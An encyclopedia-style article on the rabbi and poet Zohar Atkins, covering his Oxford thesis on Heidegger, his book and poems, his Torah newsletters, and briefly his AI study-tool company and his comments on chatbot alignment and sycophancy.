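# Zohar Atkins: Education, Writings, Teaching and Work on Artificial Intelligence

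## Education, ordination and career

Zohar Atkins is an American rabbi, poet and educator whose scholarly work concerns the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He founded Etz Hasadeh, a center for what he calls existential Torah, and writes the newsletter "What Is Called Thinking?". In 2022 he founded Lightning, an education company that makes AI study tools. Torah can mean the Five Books of Moses, which open the Hebrew Bible, or more broadly the whole body of Jewish teaching and the study of it. Most of what Atkins teaches is Torah in the broader sense.

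Journalists have recently asked Atkins to comment on AI. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (June 2026), an article on how rabbis and Jewish educators are responding to the technology, he discussed alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values its makers intend. He said that the companies all want their chatbots to do good, but someone has to define the good and decide what to do in an ethical dilemma. He also discussed sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and wondered whether a chatbot designed around Jewish habits of debate would argue back. He was building such a chatbot himself, a study partner for Jewish texts called Yochai.

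There was room for someone like Atkins in that discussion. Sara Wolkenfeld, the chief learning officer of the online text library Sefaria, told Jewish Insider that nobody in the Jewish world clearly has the job of thinking about AI. Zvika Krieger, a Berkeley rabbi who consults for Anthropic and OpenAI, said most Jewish communal leaders know little about it. The podcast Not In Heaven cites Atkins as a rabbi who expects AI to bring a renaissance in Jewish learning, and contrasts him with Eliezer Simcha Weiss of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, who has compared AI to the Golem of Prague, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

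Atkins spent his doctoral years on Heidegger's critique of modern life, well before he built any software. Heidegger wrote one of the twentieth century's best-known critiques of technology. Jewish Insider's reporter introduced Atkins as "a rabbi and philosopher" and did not mention Heidegger.

### Brown University

Atkins grew up in Montclair, New Jersey, and went to public schools there. He entered Brown University intending to major in history, he told the Associated Press in *Montclair's Zohar Atkins is Rhodes Scholar*. His first-semester courses led him to read the classics in their original languages instead. He covered five semesters of Greek in a few weeks in a summer course in New York, and that fall he read Plato's *Phaedrus* in Greek.

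Atkins told Brown Alumni Magazine (2010) that one of those first courses, Good and Evil, set his agenda for the next four years. He took from it an attitude more than a doctrine, saying that the answers to the big questions might be murky and that asking them might be as close as anyone gets to answering them.

The Brown Daily Herald (2009) reported that Atkins, a member of the class of 2010, was studying for a bachelor's degree in classics and Judaic studies and a master's in history at the same time. Later biographies, such as the one in Athenaeum Review's *Zohar Atkins*, list both degrees without dates.

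As a student he also ran a weekly two-hour poetry workshop for inmates of a maximum-security prison. For a course on mythology, he had them read the Bible, Ovid and Jorge Luis Borges and then write their own myths. He thought of this as partly moral instruction. He told Brown Alumni Magazine that a poem has to be said to somebody, and that "ethical consciousness" begins with considering how it will affect that person. In the spring of 2009 he won a student essay prize in ethics from the writer Elie Wiesel's foundation for "The Duty of Cock-Eyed Angels".

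That November he won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays all expenses for two or three years of study at the University of Oxford. He was one of 32 winners from the 805 students American colleges had endorsed that year. The selectors look for academic achievement, integrity, unselfishness, leadership and, in the old wording that The Brown Daily Herald quoted, "physical vigor".

### Oxford and Heidegger

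Rhodes Scholars often take a master's degree, but Atkins planned from the start to stay for a doctorate in theology, on the philosopher Heidegger and the German Jewish thinker Franz Rosenzweig. He expected to move to England around October 2010. He earned the doctorate at Balliol College, according to the author note in World of Books' *Books by Zohar Atkins*. The host of the podcast 18Forty introduced him as having a PhD in philosophy, but his doctorate is in theology. The error may have arisen because Oxford calls its doctorate a DPhil rather than a PhD.

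Heidegger's central concern was what he called the question of being. Philosophers had long argued about which things exist, such as bodies, minds, numbers and God. In *Being and Time* (1927) he complained that they had stopped asking what it means for anything to be. The question has substance because things can be in different ways. To a carpenter at work, a hammer is less an object than something to drive nails with, and her attention is on the nail. She looks at the hammer as a thing with a weight and a shape only when the handle breaks. A scientist who describes the hammer by its weight and shape is correct, but describes only one of the ways in which it can be.

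Heidegger approached the question through human beings, because they are the ones for whom their own existence is at issue. A person has only a limited time in which to decide how to live. Heidegger called this limit finitude and gave it a large place in the book. He argued that people mostly avoid thinking about their own death by drifting along with what everyone does, and that facing it makes a person's life their own.

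In his later work, Heidegger turned to technology. He claimed that the important thing about modern technology is the way of seeing that comes with it, rather than the machines themselves. In this way of seeing, which he called *Gestell* (translators render it as "enframing"), everything shows up as a resource to order and use. His example was the Rhine. Once engineers have built a hydroelectric plant on it, the river counts as a supply of water pressure for turning turbines. An old wooden bridge also uses the river but leaves it as it was, while the plant makes the river part of the power station. One could object that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and that people still go to look at it. Heidegger replied that they do so on tours arranged by the vacation industry, so that even the view has become a kind of stock.

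Enframing applies to people too, and Heidegger took the phrase "human resources" as a sign of it. He did not oppose turbines, and he did not think anyone could simply decide to stop seeing things this way. He thought the danger was that this way of seeing would crowd out all the others until nobody remembered them. He looked to art, especially poetry, for a way of speaking about things that does not treat them as supplies.

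*Unframing existence*, Atkins's thesis, which a library copy of the Oxford record dates to 2014, argues that Heidegger helps explain why modern conditions make it hard to be an ethical and religious person. Atkins traced the difficulty to the denial of finitude and to an "instrumentalist conception of truth", in which truth matters for what one can do with it. The first word of the title is evidently a play on "enframing". Rosenzweig was half of the original plan, but the title does not mention him.

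Two notices from 2016, including the Jewish Theological Seminary's *Two JTS Students Named to Jewish Week's "36 Under 36" List*, instead describe the thesis as a work on the theological importance of poetry. The Oxford record is better evidence of the main subject, but the two descriptions are probably compatible, because Heidegger's answer to enframing depends so much on poetry. Atkins's 2018 book, *An Ethical and Theological Appropriation of Heidegger's Critique of Modernity*, has the same title as the thesis. In an endorsement of the book, the scholar Elliot Wolfson singled out the ethical and theological weight that Atkins gives to the poetic.

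Heidegger was an awkward philosopher for a future rabbi to learn from, because he belonged to the Nazi Party from 1933 to 1945. Atkins knew the literature on this well, and in his book he defends Heidegger's thought against the charge that it is irredeemably fascist.

### Ordination

After his doctorate, Atkins went to rabbinical school rather than taking a university post in philosophy or theology. When the host of 18Forty asked why Oxford had not been enough, he said that philosophy began as a way of life but academic specialization has turned it into a profession. Professors now believe that only professors can be philosophers, he said, and everyone else believes that philosophy is not for them. Torah at its best, in his view, is for everyone, since in the Bible Moses makes the covenant with the water carriers as well as the elite. Atkins added that this explanation made his choice sound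 more like shopping than it was, because he was already Jewish and had not picked the better of two products.

In the same interview he used the Genesis story in which Jacob puts on his brother Esau's garments and their blind father hears Jacob's voice but feels Esau's hands. In Atkins's reading, Esau stands for Rome, Christianity, philosophy or whatever else is other to Judaism. He said Brown and Oxford had given him Esau's hands, and he hoped that Jacob's voice came through. He said that each side has something to contribute and that they go on wrestling, and he was careful not to call this a synthesis.

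Atkins trained as a rabbi at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, the main seminary of Conservative Judaism, which treats Jewish law as binding but evolving. The seminary gave him semikha, or rabbinic ordination. The Hebrew word means "laying on of hands," the gesture with which Moses appointed Joshua as his successor. Today a seminary or a senior rabbi grants it to a student who has learned enough Jewish law and text to teach and guide others.

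He studied there as a Wexner Graduate Fellow. The Wexner Foundation's fellowship gives future rabbis, scholars and Jewish professionals funding and four years of leadership training. Atkins was one of ten fellows in the rabbinate and Jewish studies group of Class 28. The ten came from different institutions, including Orthodox and Reform seminaries and Stanford. The foundation's announcement of the class is undated.

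In May 2016, the newspaper The Jewish Week named Atkins to its "36 Under 36", an annual list of young people whom its editors consider innovators in Jewish life. He was then in his second year at the seminary. During a year in Jerusalem, he had started a weekly two-hour session of unchoreographed meditative dance. At the Shalom Hartman Institute, he had taught "Write Your Own Talmud", which treated the Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic law and argument, as a kind of writing that students could try. He told the newspaper that his aim was to "give agency to the modern reader".

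The profile also includes an early statement of his views on technology, which seems to reflect his thesis. He said that some of society's technological progress had come with "an emphasis on efficacy and scientific truths", and that such values can crush openness, curiosity and creativity. He described modernity as a crisis for the religious person and wanted a Judaism that responded from within that crisis instead of offering ready-made answers. He later designed software for studying Torah.

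The published biographies, including those from the Hartman Institute and Plough's *Zohar Atkins*, do not give the date of his ordination. He must have been ordained between May 2016, when he was still a student, and early 2021, by which time the institute was calling him Rabbi Atkins.

### Fellowships and posts

The Shalom Hartman Institute is a center for Jewish research and education with branches in Israel and North America. Atkins was a fellow of its Kogod Research Center and belonged to the first North American cohort of David Hartman Center Fellows. The institute now describes both fellowships as former, without giving dates, but several biographies elsewhere still list him as a current fellow. He was affiliated with the institute in some capacity in February 2021, when Oxford Talks' *Dr Zohar Atkins* listed him under its name as a speaker at a seminar on the Book of Esther. The institute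 has published poems, essays and conversations of his, dated from April 2020 to July 2024. In one conversation, he discussed theology, pluralism and the medieval philosopher Maimonides with the legal scholar Noah Feldman.

Atkins's next backer, from outside the Jewish world, was Emergent Ventures, a fellowship and grant program at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University in Virginia. The economist Tyler Cowen announced the award on his blog in September 2021, in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, sixteenth cohort* (2021). It was for Atkins "to pursue a career as a public intellectual". The announcement links to Atkins's two newsletters but does not state the amount. The Mercatus Center (2018) started the program with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation to back people with ambitious ideas for improving society, and Cowen has led it since then. A colleague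 of Cowen's told George Mason University (2025) that the program makes decisions quickly and occasionally takes a risk.

Cowen's awards in that cohort went to a wide range of people, including Zena Hitz, who was setting up a project to revive the study of the classics; a doctoral student in AI; and a 17-year-old with a plan to improve sanitation in Nigeria. Several of the awards, like Atkins's, supported a career rather than a single project. The doctoral student got general career support, and Sam Enright, a student from Ireland, got an award for writing, blogging and career development.

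Atkins was also a visiting fellow in the Mercatus Center's Program on Pluralism and Civil Exchange. Pluralism here means that people with deep disagreements can share a society without one side having to win. The program looks for what the Mercatus Center's *Establish a Community* calls "confident pluralists" from across the political spectrum, and brings them together at events where they practice talking across their differences. The Mercatus Center's *Zohar Atkins* lists three subjects for his fellowship: how to model pluralistic conversation, religion and belief in a liberal society, and living with tension, including the place of compromise. It calls him a former visiting fellow but does not give the years.

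In 2016 Atkins described himself as a future "rabbi, professor, writer and thinker". His biographies list no professorship or congregation. Apart from the fellowships, they list only positions he created for himself, at Etz Hasadeh and then at Lightning, which Sapir's *Zohar Atkins* describes as "a digital-first learning community".

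## The Heidegger book and the poems

The academic publisher Palgrave Macmillan published Atkins's *An Ethical and Theological Appropriation of Heidegger's Critique of Modernity* in August 2018. Some biographies, including the one The Nation ran with a poem of his in 2020, call the same book *Unframing Existence*, which the publisher's page for Atkins gives as its subtitle.

Atkins calls the book constructive theology, meaning that he develops his own position and does not claim that Heidegger would have agreed with it. He asks how an ethical and religious person should respond to Heidegger's complaints about modern life. But he also wants to defend Heidegger against his critics, and that defense depends a good deal on what Heidegger thought.

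### The argument

Atkins takes three complaints from Heidegger. Two of them, against the instrumental view of truth and the denial of finitude, also appear in Atkins's thesis. Finitude matters because a person who lived forever could put off every choice without losing anything, so no choice would mean much. The third is that modern culture teaches people to regard human beings as, in Heidegger's phrase, "the most important raw material". All three are complaints about the outlook that Heidegger called enframing.

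Atkins thinks Heidegger diagnosed the problem well but was vague about the cure. He attributes this partly to Heidegger's suspicion that the craving for measurable solutions is itself a symptom. Heidegger also believed that theory alone could not help and that people would have to live out a different way of thinking. Atkins accepts both cautions but still proposes listening and gratitude as a response. A person who really listens to a friend is not trying to get anything out of what the friend says, and a person who is grateful for a life that will end no longer treats its limits as a defect.

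An obvious difficulty is that recommending gratitude because it helps with the problems of modernity means recommending it for its usefulness, which was the first of the complaints. Atkins could reply that nobody manages to be grateful as a technique, so gratitude helps only people who have stopped thinking of it as a cure. That seems right about gratitude, but it leaves readers of the book in an odd position, because they have just read that gratitude is a cure.

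The rest of the argument depends on an unusual sense of "ontology". Ordinarily, ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies being. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger also used the word for letting things show themselves as they are, and Atkins argues that everyone does this all the time. Interpreting a situation brings part of it into focus and covers up the rest. A doctor who sees a patient as a case of pneumonia will notice the lungs and may miss the patient's fear. On this view, the doctor is doing ontology, well or badly, even if the doctor has never heard the word.

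Atkins declines to define "Being". He treats the word as a placeholder for something that language always gets slightly wrong, closer to a word in a prayer than to a technical term. Charles Conway, an independent scholar who reviewed Atkins's book for the website Reading Religion in May 2020, explains "Being" as "meaningfulness". Conway's definition makes the book much easier to follow, but Atkins warns against definitions of this sort.

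### Levinas and Adorno

Emmanuel Levinas, a French Jewish philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, made the objection that Atkins most wants to answer. Levinas held that another person's need makes a claim on us before we understand anything about that person. He thought that Heidegger, by starting from the understanding of being, turned other people into one more thing to understand. In a note, Atkins quotes a passage in which Levinas makes this point from a midrash, a rabbinic story that expands on the Bible. In the story, God warns the newly created world that it will return to chaos unless Israel accepts the Torah. Levinas concludes that the meaning of being is "to realize the Torah". For Levinas, the world exists so that people can be good in it, and a philosopher who begins with being and gets to goodness later has the order wrong.

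Atkins replies that the objection assumes the narrow sense of ontology, in which it is a theory and putting it first does mean theorizing before helping anyone. In the broader sense, ontology is a person's openness to whatever he meets, which already includes how he treats other people. Atkins reads Heidegger as asking for ethics and theology without metaphysics, which here means the habit of explaining everything through fixed concepts. A metaphysical ethics might deduce duties from a settled definition of human nature. Atkins wants an ethics that keeps such definitions open to question, and his chapter on the subject has "Restoration of Questionability" in its title. In theology, according to Conway, Atkins emphasizes a possible encounter with God rather than talk about God.

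Other scholars had read Heidegger in a similar way. Nelson (2008), in *Heidegger and the Questionability of the Ethical*, found in Heidegger an implicit ethics of encounter, based on how a person responds to others and to the world rather than on rules or a list of virtues. So the reply succeeds against the view that Heidegger's philosophy has no room for ethics.

It is less clear that it succeeds against Levinas, who objected to putting ontology before ethics. Atkins devotes a chapter to the experience of being needed, which sounds like Levinas, but its title, "Being Needed by Being, Being Needed by Others", puts Being first. Levinas could ask what Being has to do with a hungry man at the door. Atkins could answer that somebody has to see him as a hungry man rather than a nuisance, and that this seeing is what he means by ontology. They would then disagree about whether the duty to feed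 the man depends on someone seeing him properly. Levinas seems to have the stronger position, because a householder who sees only a nuisance has the same duty and is morally worse for not recognizing it.

*The Question of Ethics*, a book partly about Heidegger, raises a different worry. It argues that Heidegger questioned ethics with exceptional force, then weakened that questioning by slipping into a kind of piety toward being. Atkins would presumably not deny the piety, since his own remedies are gratitude and listening. But if the book is right, those remedies may work against the questioning he values in Heidegger.

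A Jewish reader might also think of Abraham Joshua Heschel, who taught at the seminary where Atkins later trained. In *Who Is Man?* (1965), Heschel offered a biblical theology as an alternative to Heidegger, though according to *God, Being, Pathos*, an essay on the dispute, he did not interpret Heidegger adequately. In his notes, Atkins cites Heschel's belief that God needs man and contrasts it with Maimonides's view that God needs nothing. In the chapter on being needed, Atkins argues that Being needs finite people in order to reveal its meaning. This is close to Heschel's idea, with Being in place of God, and suggests that Heschel and Heidegger had more in common than Heschel thought.

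Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher and social critic, objected to Heidegger on political grounds. He called Heidegger's thought "fascist to its innermost core" and attacked its vocabulary for letting people sound profound about existence while ignoring the society they lived in. Atkins points out in a note that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought Adorno ended up very close to Heidegger, and that Adorno wrote in a letter that Heidegger was not so different from him and his colleagues. Both men distrusted thinking that only calculates, but this does not settle the charge of fascism, because two people can share a criticism of modern life and one of them can still be drawn to fascism by that criticism. Atkins partly agrees with Adorno's side about the vocabulary. He says that Heidegger's "cult-like language" can trap readers, and he keeps only a few of the terms, such as Dasein, the word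 for the kind of being that humans are.

The same criticism applies to religion. According to the publisher's description, Atkins's book defends spirituality but also holds it accountable "for its lapses into the mundane". A believer who values prayer for its results has the same instrumental attitude as the engineer at the dam. In *How I Did It*, an essay about his poems, Atkins (2018) wrote more bluntly that once people ask whether the thing poems reach for is God, Being or truth, they are asking about "branding rather than experience".

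### Heidegger's Nazism and the book's reception

Atkins could not build an ethics on Heidegger without addressing Heidegger's support for the Nazi Party. Conway, who says that nothing can justify that support or Heidegger's failure to repent of it, describes Atkins's response as a tactical move to theory. Atkins holds that ontology and ethics are "categorically distinct, yet existentially and phenomenologically imbricated" (overlapping). Heidegger's ontology requires an open and questioning attitude but does not prescribe actions, so Atkins can use it without considering Heidegger's conduct. Atkins presumably also discusses the Black Notebooks, private notebooks containing antisemitic remarks that began to appear in print in 2014, since a bookseller's listing for him includes them among its keywords.

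This is hard to reconcile with the reply to Levinas. Atkins needs ontology to be ethical already in order to answer Levinas, but neutral enough that a Nazi could get it right if Heidegger's politics are not to spoil it. He could say that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a good life. That is consistent, but it is a much weaker claim than the one the publisher uses to advertise the book, that Heidegger's thought is an ethical project. It also does not explain why Heidegger, who put so much emphasis on questioning, did so little of it in 1933.

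Conway does not press any of this. He calls the book a timely rehabilitation of Heidegger's ontology, praises its clarity and its footnotes, and recommends it for graduate seminars. He thinks Atkins has produced "the outline of a plausible ethical system" for theists whose faith tolerates questions. He guesses that Heidegger would have approved, because Heidegger once said in a lecture that theology may draw on ontology if it chooses.

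The warmest praise appears on the publisher's page, to promote the book. Elliot Wolfson, a scholar of Jewish mysticism whose work Atkins cites, wrote that the ethics would speak "to both theists and non-theists", although Conway, writing independently, thought it was for theists. George Pattison, a theologian at Glasgow, called the book "a work of thinking and a work of prayer". He was hardly neutral, as the library record for Atkins's thesis lists a G. Pattison as a contributor, probably because he supervised it.

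### From the thesis to the poems

Heidegger used the word "poetry" for much more than verse. Plunkett (2024) describes how Heidegger offered "dwelling", a different way of living in the world, to counter the problems he saw in modern technology. Atkins has a chapter on dwelling poetically, which for him means responding to the world without trying to master it or giving up on it. *All Pages*, an Oxford listing from the Centre for Philosophical Theology, includes a conversation between Atkins and the philosopher Kate Kirkpatrick called "From Propositions to Poetry: How Heidegger's Thought Can Save Theology". None of this work required Atkins to write poems himself.

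Atkins says he began to read and write poems "as a form of resistance" because he found it absurd to write a thesis full of statements about Heidegger, who thought statements were inadequate. He was also frustrated at rabbinical school, where he wanted to interpret texts with the daring of the old mystics but his teachers expected him to put them in historical context. He still denied being a poet, and said that calling himself one would feel a bit like calling himself an idolater.

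Atkins won the Oxonian Review's poetry prize in 2012, during his doctorate, according to a bookseller's note on his *Nineveh*. PN Review, a British poetry magazine, published his poems from 2016 to 2020. In 2018 he won an Eric Gregory Award, which the Society of Authors gives to several poets under 30 each year, according to Seren Books' *Bethany Handley wins Eric Gregory Award* (2026). His work also appeared in *New Poetries VII*, an anthology of new poets from the publisher Carcanet.

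"System Baby", one of the poems that won him the award, is the life story of someone who files for moral bankruptcy at six and hires a ghost to write a LinkedIn profile at twenty. It looks like a parody of a passage in the Mishnah, the early rabbinic code, which assigns a task to each age: ten for studying Mishnah, thirteen for the commandments, twenty for a pursuit, thirty for strength. Atkins uses all four. The poem has fourteen lines, like a sonnet, and turns at the ninth, as many sonnets do. In that line the speaker reaches 120, the age at which Moses died, as a piece of gum stuck in a shoe. The poem closes by advising the reader not to let others "humanize you", where one expects "dehumanize". Readers could connect this with Heidegger's doubts about humanism, but they don't need to know Heidegger to get the joke.

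*Self Portrait as a Poetry Bot* (Atkins, 2018) uses a stricter form. The second line of each four-line stanza returns, sometimes slightly changed, as the first line of the next, much as in a pantoum, a form built on repeated lines. Toward the end, the last lines of stanzas two to nine return one by one in reverse order. The speakers are graduates of "the Void" who measure their loyalty in clicks and donations and feel guilty about unopened email. They also talk about leaving Egypt, and about stars whose arrival sets a time "between priests and beggars". This alludes to the opening pages of the Talmud, where the rabbis set the time of the evening prayer by the stars, by when priests eat, and by when a poor man eats his bread. In 2018 a poetry bot was often a simple program that shuffled ready-made phrases, and Atkins's lines are arranged in roughly that way. The bot in the title is a self-portrait,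 so he seems to be laughing at his own habits more than at machines.

### *Nineveh*

Carcanet published Atkins's first poetry collection, *Nineveh*, in May 2019. Nineveh is the city where God sends the reluctant prophet Jonah. Carcanet describes the poems as modern midrash. In them, Cain and Abel are business executives, Ishmael is a Palestinian dying in an Israeli hospital, and God is a perfectionist who puts off work by binge-watching television. The publisher also credits poetry with a "saving power", a phrase that Heidegger took from the poet Hölderlin for his essay on technology.

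In the opening poem, "Protest", God says "Let there be light" and angels arrive with placards defending the darkness. One reads "Down with the visible!" The scene is a joke about campus politics, but it also closely resembles the monograph's claim that revealing one thing conceals another.

"Two Great Lights" retells the story of King Solomon and the two women who claim the same baby. In the Bible, Solomon offers to cut the child in half, and the real mother reveals herself by giving the child up. In Atkins's version, the false mother passes for the real one because she "knew the famous tale of Solomon", and a test of sincerity stops working once people have read about it. The title comes from the creation story, in which God makes the sun and the moon. The rabbis added that the moon complained about two kings sharing one crown and God told it to make itself smaller, so that story is also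 about a bad way of dividing something.

Two other poems come closer to the thesis. In "Dear Guru", Atkins addresses someone "beyond subject" and, "let's not kid ourselves, object", then calls them a whoopee cushion. He had earnestly looked for a way past subject and object in the monograph, so here he is making fun of his own terms. In a version of Walt Whitman's "Song of Myself", the speaker is his own email list and advertises jobs and fellowships "for myself by myself to myself". He cheerfully turns himself into raw material in Heidegger's sense.

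Daniel Pukkila's 2020 review of *Nineveh* for the Dundee Review of the Arts (DURA) quotes all four poems. He called the book "an astounding debut" and admired Atkins's knowledge of rabbinic literature. His one reservation was that some of the poems seem "unpolished and raw", and he cited "Dear Guru" as a poem in which the reader watches the poet think. Atkins might not have minded this criticism, since he says he does not want to know what line will come next, though poems written that way can still need revising.

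The magazine poems also mix learning with puns. *Fake Judaism*, published in PN Review in 2017, places a "Pinteresting Gentile" inside the *pintele yid*, a Yiddish phrase for the spark of Jewishness that nobody can lose. The speaker compares himself to Esau, the exhausted hunter, sniffing the air for lentils. Atkins later said he had acquired Esau's hands at Brown and Oxford.

The Lehrhaus, an online journal of Jewish ideas, lists eight contributions by Atkins, most of them tied to the Jewish calendar or the news. Two are for Tisha be-Av, the fast that mourns the destruction of the Temples, and one is on the weekly Torah reading about Korach, who rebelled against Moses. "Can One Delegate Holocaust Metaphors?" turns a dispute about who may invoke the Holocaust into a Talmudic legal question, and "Going Viral" is about the pandemic. He does not seem to have gathered the later poems into a second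 book. The Shalom Hartman Institute's biography of him, which dates from after his fellowships there, lists *Nineveh* as his only collection.

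## Etz Hasadeh and "What Is Called Thinking?"

Atkins started a weekly Torah newsletter, Etz Hasadeh, about three months before *Nineveh* came out. Jewish Insider's *Meet the Substack rabbi* (2021) placed the newsletter's second anniversary in February 2021, which suggests he founded it around February 2019. The Shalom Hartman Institute posted a notice of the anniversary on February 9. Atkins first sent the newsletter through the mailing service TinyLetter, then moved it to the newsletter platform Substack in 2020. By the anniversary it had more than 1,300 subscribers.

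### Etz Hasadeh

*Etz hasadeh*, Hebrew for "tree of the field", comes from a law of war in Deuteronomy 20:19. An army besieging a city may eat from the fruit trees around it but may not cut them down. The reason the verse gives is ambiguous because biblical Hebrew has no question marks. It can mean "Is a tree of the field a person, that you should besiege it?" or "A person is a tree of the field." A passage in the Talmud applies the second reading to teachers: students should eat from a worthy scholar, meaning learn from him, and cut down an unworthy one.

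Atkins told Jewish Insider that places for intimate discussion of ancient texts are trees of the field, which people need to preserve in "an increasingly virtual and fast-paced world". Although the newsletter is sent by email, he said that some families read it aloud over Sabbath dinner and that some couples study it together, including couples in which one partner is converting to Judaism.

The Mercatus Center's biography of Atkins calls Etz Hasadeh "A Center for Existential Torah", while the one from Tikvah, a Jewish educational organization, calls it a Substack newsletter. Neither biography gives a separate founding date for the center or mentions a building, staff or courses. The center may be mostly a name for Atkins's own teaching, with the newsletter as its main activity.

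Atkins does not seem to have published a formal definition of existential Torah. He told Jewish Insider that he wanted to teach Torah through "an existential lens" and wanted people to have fun thinking about the meaning of life. In practice, this means asking what a passage has to do with how a reader lives. When he wrote about Eden in *Etz Hasadeh* in October 2025, he asked why God would create a tree and then forbid people to eat from it. A historian might instead ask who wrote the story and when, and a legal scholar might ask what rules follow from it.

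He also brings in books from outside the tradition. To explain why the Israelites broke into song after leaving Egypt, he turned to Plato's *Republic* and the American poet Louis Zukofsky. David Bashevkin, the Orthodox rabbi who hosts 18Forty, told Jewish Insider that the result was "an essay, a think piece" rather than a typical d'var Torah, a short talk or essay on a passage of Torah. Another subscriber, Ronnie Scharfman, said the essays use difficult books to get at ordinary problems, and liked that the writing was "not up in the stratosphere".

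The post for November 21, 2025 is called "I Am Esav", using the Hebrew form of Esau. Jacob says nearly this when he dresses in Esau's clothes and lies to their father. Rashi, the most widely studied medieval commentator, cleared Jacob of lying by reading his sentence as two: "I am the one bringing you food; Esau is your firstborn." Atkins's subtitle, "The Theology of 'Fake it til you make it'", suggests that in his reading Jacob does lie, but grows into the lie.

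The risk of reading this way is that someone who comes to the Bible with a question about his own life will probably find an answer there, whether or not the text contains one. Atkins's teachers at rabbinical school insisted on historical context, which can show that a reading is wrong. His best defense is that the rabbis who wrote midrash took at least as many liberties, and Bashevkin credits him with a "neo-midrashic curiosity". But that defense shows only that the practice is traditional, not how to tell a good reading from a bad one.

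In 2021 Atkins expected to turn the newsletter into a book, and the Mercatus Center lists a forthcoming Bible commentary. The commentary does not seem to have appeared, and his Hartman Institute biography does not mention it.

### "What Is Called Thinking?"

By February 2021 Atkins had also started a daily newsletter, "What Is Called Thinking?", named after a lecture course by Heidegger. Heidegger gave the course at Freiburg in 1951 and 1952, after a postwar ban on his teaching had ended. The German title, *Was heißt Denken?*, is a pun, because *heißen* can mean both "to be called" and "to call on someone to do something". Heidegger was asking both what the word "thinking" means and what calls on people to think, and he considered the second question more important.

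Heidegger's best-known claim in the lectures is that the most thought-provoking thing about the age is that people are still not thinking. He knew that they were calculating, planning and doing research. He also said that science does not think, meaning that a physicist can measure motion but cannot find out by experiment what physics is. A physicist could fairly answer that working out what a strange result means is thinking by any normal standard, but Heidegger was reserving the word for one kind of reflection, which makes his claim sound less scandalous.

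Heidegger also said that people learn what swimming is only by getting into the river, not by reading a treatise on it. Atkins, who describes "What Is Called Thinking?" as his philosophical diary, similarly says that he cannot state directly what thinking is but hopes to demonstrate it as a practice "akin to prayer or running". Heidegger connected *Denken* (thinking) with *Danken* (thanking) in the same lectures, so the title also recalls the gratitude that Atkins recommends in his monograph.

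*What Is Called Thinking?* has become less frequent. The directory Reletter lists it as a weekly with about 460 issues, but Atkins posted at most twice a month in the second half of 2025. Reletter gives its motto as "Questions To Stupefy and Inspire". Stupefying people has a philosophical precedent in Plato's *Meno*, where a frustrated Meno compares Socrates to a stingray that numbs whoever touches it.

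Some issues, which Atkins calls boxes, are numbered lists of things he has been reading and thinking about. One starts with a Gallup poll on Americans' declining confidence in higher education. In another he argues that experts differ from beginners more in how they group, or "chunk," what they know than in how much they know, and that Jethro taught Moses to chunk. In Exodus, Moses wears himself out judging every dispute himself until Jethro, his father-in-law, tells him to appoint chiefs over thousands, hundreds, fifties and tens.

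Atkins's *Ibn Paquda, Kevin Kelly, Google, Purim, Tzimtzum* (March 2024) pairs Bahya ibn Paquda's reading of the Shema with career advice from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Ibn Paquda, a Jewish philosopher in eleventh-century Spain, divided the prayer "Hear, O Israel, the Lord our God is One" into three claims: "the Lord" affirms that God exists, "our God" that God has a relationship with us, and "is One" that God is in everything. Kelly's advice is "Don't be the best, be the only." Both concern being one of a kind, but a person becomes the only one by standing apart from others, whereas ibn Paquda's God is one by being present in all things.

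The essays Atkins published in *What Is Called Thinking?* in 2025 cover a wide range of subjects. "Sorrowful Wisdom" (July 2) contrasts Ecclesiastes with the philosophers. Aristotle thought contemplation made for the happiest life, while Ecclesiastes says that more wisdom brings more grief. "Defending the Trinity" (June 12) is a surprising title for a rabbi, since Jewish thinkers have traditionally rejected the doctrine. In the subtitle, Atkins says that the medievals were right and that modern people are too skeptical to appreciate them.

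"The Questions Behind the Principles" (October 20) is about how to approach Maimonides' thirteen principles of faith, a twelfth-century list that includes God's existence and unity, the divine origin of the Torah and the resurrection of the dead. Atkins had earlier told 18Forty that some people want a manual with thirteen principles and arguments against the competition, but that this was not his way. His title suggests a compromise in which readers take the principles seriously by first asking what questions they were meant to answer.

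### Philosophy and Judaism

In the 18Forty interview, Atkins gave his fullest account of how philosophy and Judaism fit together. The interview probably dates from late 2021, because Bashevkin mentions a new fellowship connected with Peter Thiel, which sounds like the Emergent Ventures award. 18Forty re-released it in October 2025.

Bashevkin began with an argument the comedian Ricky Gervais had made on television. Gervais said that if someone destroyed every book, people would eventually rediscover the same science, but the holy books would not come back as they were. Atkins conceded that people probably wouldn't reinvent animal sacrifice, and that there could have been twelve plagues in Egypt instead of ten. But he put the need to go from slavery to freedom in the same class as two plus two equals four. He returned to the argument in a June 2025 essay, "Defending Revelation: A Reply to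 Ricky Gervais".

His concession covers a large part of Judaism, because much of the religion consists of specific practices, which people would be least likely to invent again. He also tells people to start with the practices, in keeping with the order of the Israelites' words at Sinai, *na'aseh v'nishma*, "we will do and we will understand". Philosophers want to understand first, he said, and then never act because there is always more to understand. He admitted to the same fault. He advised people to put on tefillin, the leather boxes worn for morning prayer, or wave a palm branch on the festival of Sukkot, and work out later what it means.

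In September 2022 he went further in *In Defense of Thoughtless Ritualism*, subtitled "Bad Religion is Actually Better Than You Think". The philosopher Agnes Callard called it a good essay but was "pretty sure" that what it described already existed at Vibecamp, a gathering for people who know one another online.

A cult could also advise people to do first, so Atkins needs a reason to prefer one set of practices to another. He borrows one from Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist, who used skeptical arguments against reason. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient source for these arguments, pointed out that a straight stick looks bent in water, which raises the question of why we should trust how it looks in air. Montaigne concluded that if he could not prove Catholicism, he could not prove anything else either, so he might as well keep what he knew. Atkins said that, as a Jew, he was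 in much the same position, and that tradition was "a better horse to bet on".

This works for someone who already has a tradition, though it would have kept Montaigne a Protestant if he had been born one. Atkins accepts this. He told Bashevkin that he was not trying to persuade people to be more observant, and he believes that the Torah has many valid readings, as the rabbis did when they said it has seventy faces. Bashevkin asked about the online rationalists around the blogs Slate Star Codex and LessWrong, who try to reason in a Bayesian way, adjusting the strength of their beliefs as evidence comes in. Atkins replied that a person could read the Torah like that and be authentically Jewish, although he did not read it that way himself.

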